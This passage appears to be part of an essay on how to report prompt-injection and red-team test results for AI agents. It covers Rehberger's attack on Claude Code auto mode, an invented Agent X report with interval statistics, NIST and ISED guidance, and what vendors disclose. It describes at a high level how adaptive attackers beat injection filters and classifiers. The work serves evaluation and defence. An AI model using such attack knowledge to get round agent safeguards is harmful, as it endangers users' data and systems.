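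The attack may not be the kind that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that it isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. Each of the agent's steps was reasonable on its own, and the harm came from the environment in which it acted. A test with 72 held-out injections doesn't measure how an agent handles an attack that contains no injected instruction.

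The Trajectory Labs result is good evidence that someone who sends ready-made injections to many Claude Code users will rarely succeed, provided those injections resemble the ones in the test. It doesn't show that auto mode stops a determined attacker, and Rehberger's three successes in five runs are enough to refute that claim. Rehberger's result doesn't show how often users will meet such an attack, how many attackers could design one, or how many failed ideas came before it. The 720 attempts are more relevant to a company worried about mass attacks, and the five runs are more relevant to one with secrets that an expert might spend a week trying to steal.

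A count of successful attacks also leaves out what happened afterwards. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the safeguard, auto mode, blocked the command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and closed the report as "Informative", meaning it didn't consider the attack a vulnerability to fix. By his paraphrase, the company regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. In its view, protection against attacks assembled from harmless-looking steps has to come from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Rehberger considers this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's publicity for the 0.00% result. Crosley thinks the response was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property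 of the product. The August post did warn that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A new version of Claude Code, released on 1 September, narrowed what auto mode approves and added a prompt before the agent first reads files outside its working folders. Crosley points out that the release notes don't claim either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Five more runs of the old attack could show a large drop in its success rate, but someone with Rehberger's skill would have to try adapting the attack to find out whether the new version is harder to break.

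## Writing the report

The argument over Claude Code's auto mode depended on facts that the 0.00% figure leaves out, such as which model the testers had tuned the attacks against and whether the attacker could revise them after a failure. Readers need these facts to judge a pass rate, and most take only a line to report.

### What to include

A report in this order gives readers the claim first and then the means of checking it:

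1. The claim, in one sentence that names the quantity the rate estimates.
2. The system: model version, harness, effort setting, permissions and safeguards.
3. The attacker: what they could read, change and know, how many attempts they had, and what changed between attempts.
4. The attacks: who wrote them, when, how the tester selected them, and who had seen them before the test.
5. The number of scenarios and attempts.
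6. The judge, and its error rate in a hand check of this test's runs.
7. The baseline, and every condition in which it differed from the tested system.
8. Results by category, with counts and intervals.
9. Utility, with and without attacks.
10. Excluded and repeated runs, with the reason for each.
11. Known gaps.
12. Who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

A model's name often doesn't identify the system that was tested. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A result for one may not hold for the other.

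The system can also change during the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began three weeks before OpenAI released the model. With the system-level classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of the tests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers" could therefore be close to 0% or exactly 100%, depending on the variant. SecureBio avoids this ambiguity by giving the dates of access and the safeguards on each variant.

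A report's list of known gaps should include any measure dropped since the last report. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic dropped its direct prompt injection metric from the card for Claude Opus 4.6 because it considered indirect injection more important to companies. VentureBeat finds the reasoning sound but says the change makes comparisons between years harder. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that it used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk, but readers need to know about it to form their own view.

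A correct result can be misleading if the developer who paid for the test can veto publication, though payment alone doesn't make a result wrong. Suppose a developer hires ten testers, and each tries an agent on 30 independent scenarios, with a 10% chance of failure in each. There is a 35% chance that at least one tester will find no failures. If one does and the developer blocks the other nine reports, the public will see only the clean one.

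### A completed report

The invented test of 80 scenarios and 400 attempts described earlier has counts but no context. Here is the rest of its report, with equally invented details for a product called Agent X:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often an outsider who can plant text in one place succeeds at least once in five attempts |
| System | Agent X 3.2 in its standard harness, medium effort, injection filter on |
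| Attacker | Can edit one email, code comment or web page; doesn't know the agent's instructions; tries five different texts without feedback |
| Attacks | The testers wrote 400 texts in October 2026, kept all of them, and showed them to nobody outside the team |
| Size | 80 scenarios with five attempts each, run on 9–13 November 2026 |
| Judge | A program checked the final state and tool calls; a person confirmed all 24 successes and found no missed ones in a random 100 of the other 376 runs |
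| Baseline | The same agent with the filter off, facing the same texts on the same days; 19 of 80 scenarios broke |
| Utility | Without attacks, 70 of 80 user tasks completed with the filter on and 71 with it off; under attack, 324 of 400 completed, including 14 in which the attack also succeeded |
| Repeated runs | Nine runs crashed before the agent read the planted text, and the testers repeated them |
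| Gaps | No adaptive attacker, no shared calendars, English only |
| Funding | The vendor paid; it could correct factual errors in a draft but could not stop or delay publication |

The results by category, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| Category | Scenarios | Successful attempts | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios broken | At-least-once rate, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 0 of 200 | 0.0% (0–8.8%) | 0 | 0.0% (0–8.8%) |
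| Email | 24 | 6 of 120 | 5.0% (1.9–12.3%) | 4 | 16.7% (6.7–35.9%) |
| Browsing | 16 | 18 of 80 | 22.5% (10.7–41.3%) | 7 | 43.8% (23.1–66.8%) |
| All | 80 | 24 of 400 | 6.0% (3.1–11.2%) | 11 | 13.8% (7.9–23.0%) |

These Wilson intervals treat scenarios, not attempts, as independent. Calculating them for the attempt-level rates requires the number of successes in each scenario. The four broken email scenarios had 2, 2, 1 and 1 successes, and the seven broken browsing scenarios had 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Treating the 80 browsing attempts as independent would have given an interval of 14.7–32.8%, which is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

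The entry on the judge leaves some doubt about the count of 24 successes. If the program had missed nine successes among the other 376 runs, the true count would be 33, but a random sample of 100 of those runs would still have a 6% chance of containing none of the nine. With only 400 runs, a person could read them all to find the true count.

The data support this headline:

> With its filter on, Agent X gave in to an outsider at least once in 11 of 80 scenarios (13.8%, 95% interval 7.9–23.0%). The outsider had five prewritten attempts at each scenario. Browsing was the weakest category, with failures in 7 of 16 scenarios.

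They don't support this one:

> Agent X blocks 94% of attacks.

The 94% is a share of all attempts, half of which were in coding. The figure for browsing alone is 77.5%. The word "attacks" also suggests attacks in general, including those by people who revise their text after each failure, which the testers didn't try.

The baseline supports the separate claim that the filter helps. Ten scenarios broke only with the filter off, and two broke only with it on. If the filter made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.9% of the time.

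### What official guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices are voluntary and cover both language models and agents. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The practices have three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

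According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and not generalise beyond what they tested. The Agent X headline of 94% follows none of these recommendations. It has no interval or stated conditions, and it extends a result for prewritten texts to every kind of attack.

CAISI's draft is written for automated benchmarks, so it fits a fixed suite of planted attacks better than a test in which a team of specialists spends a week rewriting one email. CAISI expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out both red-team testing and agent evaluations, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. Someone testing whether attackers can hijack an agent therefore has to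 adapt guidance written for simpler tests.

Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), a member of the same network, takes a broader view in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks them to explain the context of use, including whether the result concerns a single trial or a user who tries hundreds of versions of the same request, which in an adversarial test means the number of attempts the attacker gets.

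ISED expects report templates to become more common, and NIST has drafted some for public documentation of AI systems (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*). But ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming. The twelve items above could also be gamed, because a developer could complete them all and still choose easy scenarios, so the scenarios need an outside check as well.

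### What developers and evaluators disclose

VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by early 2026. The OpenAI and Google rows in the table come from that comparison. The rest of the table comes from Anthropic's newer cards, the November 2026 report on Reflection's open-weight model Beam, and the front page of Gray Swan's tracker.

| Publisher and system | Attack success rates | Repeated attempts | With and without safeguards |
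|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | By working environment, with counts | Up to 200 per scenario | Both |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Benchmark scores, not split by environment | Not published | Not published |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Improvement on earlier models only | Not published | Not published |
| Reflection, Beam | By test suite, with counts | Up to 200 per scenario, in a commissioned test | Both, for its own harness |
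| Gray Swan, tracker's front page | Per attempt, by benchmark or competition | Not on the front page | Not on the front page |

OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since that comparison, and OpenAI now reports direct and indirect attacks separately. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, so the failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%. The precision of these scores depends on the number of attempts, not on the number of decimal places. With 1,000 independent attempts, the margin of error on the 2.87% would be about ±1.0 percentage points, and with 10,000 it would be about ±0.3.

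Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nearly follows the template when it describes the company's own injection tests. Reflection adapted AgentDojo and a related suite, AgentDyn, to its harness, Mirror, and kept the harness at one version of its code. It ran 949 AgentDojo attacks and 560 AgentDyn attacks for each model and setting. The report also explains what Reflection changed from the original benchmarks, including a 2,000-character limit on tool outputs, and warns that the results aren't directly comparable to published ones.

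Mirror's standard instructions include a short policy telling the agent to ignore commands in tool outputs. These are the results for Beam with and without it:

| Suite | Attack success rate, no policy | Attack success rate, policy | Tasks completed under attack, no policy | Tasks completed under attack, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted AgentDojo | 3.1% | 0.3% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| Adapted AgentDyn | 3.6% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% |

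Reflection explains that a zero means no observed successes in these runs, and that the tests measured resistance to a single fixed message in which the attacker poses as the user. Few developers' headlines are that careful. However, the tables have no confidence intervals. For zero successes in 560 independent runs, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.5%, but the second suite has only 60 user tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to 4.9%. Reflection also reports that its model-based judge agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time, but this was in a test of refusals in conversation, so it doesn't validate the scoring of the injection tests.

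A much stronger attacker got different results against the same model. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated attacker called Shade, which had up to 200 attempts per scenario. The injection part used 85 recorded agent sessions. Across four areas, including indirect injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The two tests also covered different systems, because Gray Swan used its own harness or one called OpenClaw instead of Mirror. A reader who saw only the 0.0% would not know how much persistence helped attackers.

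Gray Swan's tracker handles dates and corrections well. Each chart has a measurement date, and the changelog lists revisions, most recently on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a changelog. The tracker's latest competition, in November, covered 24 models, and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Some of the companies whose models Gray Swan ranks are also its customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Reflection, one of those customers, says Gray Swan built its recurring injection competition in partnership with government institutes and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and the tracker links to an independence policy. But a report that cites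 a Gray Swan test should state whether the developer paid for it.

"External testing" can also mean several things. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders test the model, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how OpenAI tests it. A reviewer who approved the method hasn't confirmed the result, so a report should specify what kind of work each outside organisation did.

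### Readers who need one number

Many readers have to make a yes-or-no decision and won't study twelve items. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. Choosing a single figure before the test also stops a vendor from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

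It is reasonable to ask for a single number if the sentence reporting it also gives the unit, the attacker's budget, the interval and the worst category. The headline for Agent X does this in under 50 words. Without the unit, readers couldn't tell whether 13.8% refers to attempts or scenarios, and if the budget were missing, they might assume the rate holds for an attacker with unlimited attempts. Leaving out the worst category would mislead readers most, because they wouldn't see the 43.8% rate in browsing.

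For someone buying or insuring an agent, the most useful single number may be the upper end of the interval for the work the agent will do. Suppose a buyer will accept an agent that breaks in up to 20% of scenarios within five attempts. Agent X meets that limit for coding, where the upper end is 8.8%. For email, the observed rate is 16.7% but the upper end is 35.9%, so the test was too small to show that the agent meets the limit. If the observed rate stayed the same, the vendor would need about 550 email scenarios to bring the upper end down to 20%.

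This rule is strict and will sometimes reject a safe agent because the test was small. But it makes the vendor responsible for reducing the uncertainty, which it can do by paying for a larger test, and removes the incentive to run a small one and hope for a lucky result. The buyer still needs to check that the attacks in the test resemble the ones it expects.

### Results without the attacks

Some developers and testers worry that a detailed report will help attackers, and it can if it includes working attacks. ISED compares publishing a jailbreak test in full to giving the public a step-by-step playbook.

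A tester can report that 7 of 16 browsing scenarios broke without revealing the text that broke them. That result could help an attacker decide where to start, so publishing it carries some risk, but a serious attacker can find out by trying a few web pages. A buyer usually can't do that and depends on the report. Gray Swan already offers the data behind its charts under an open licence and keeps the benchmark items private.

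ISED recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. For an agent test, that could mean:

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Counts and intervals by category, the attacker's access and budget, how the testers wrote and checked the attacks, and harmless examples |
| Government institutes and independent auditors | The scenarios, transcripts and a sample of the attacks, under a confidentiality agreement |
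| Developer of the tested system | The attacks that worked, with enough detail to fix the weaknesses |

If a test finds a severe weakness, the tester may delay publishing the results until the developer has had time to fix it. The delay should have a fixed end date, because otherwise the developer could block publication indefinitely.

Details of a defence are harder to classify. Reflection published the full wording of Mirror's policy, so other researchers can repeat the test or try the same instructions on another model. An attacker can also study the wording to look for a way around it. Reflection's tests can't show how well the policy would hold up against such an attacker, because they used the same fixed message with and without the policy. Keeping the wording secret would have made the 0.0% result harder to check without making the policy any stronger against someone who guessed its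 contents.

ISED advises evaluators to withhold from public reports any feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help malicious actors. Taken literally, this advice would let a developer hide almost anything, including the category where the agent did worst. ISED guards against this by making transparency the default and asking evaluators to share a high-level description even when they withhold the data. The report can also list what the tester withheld, why, and who outside the company has inspected it.
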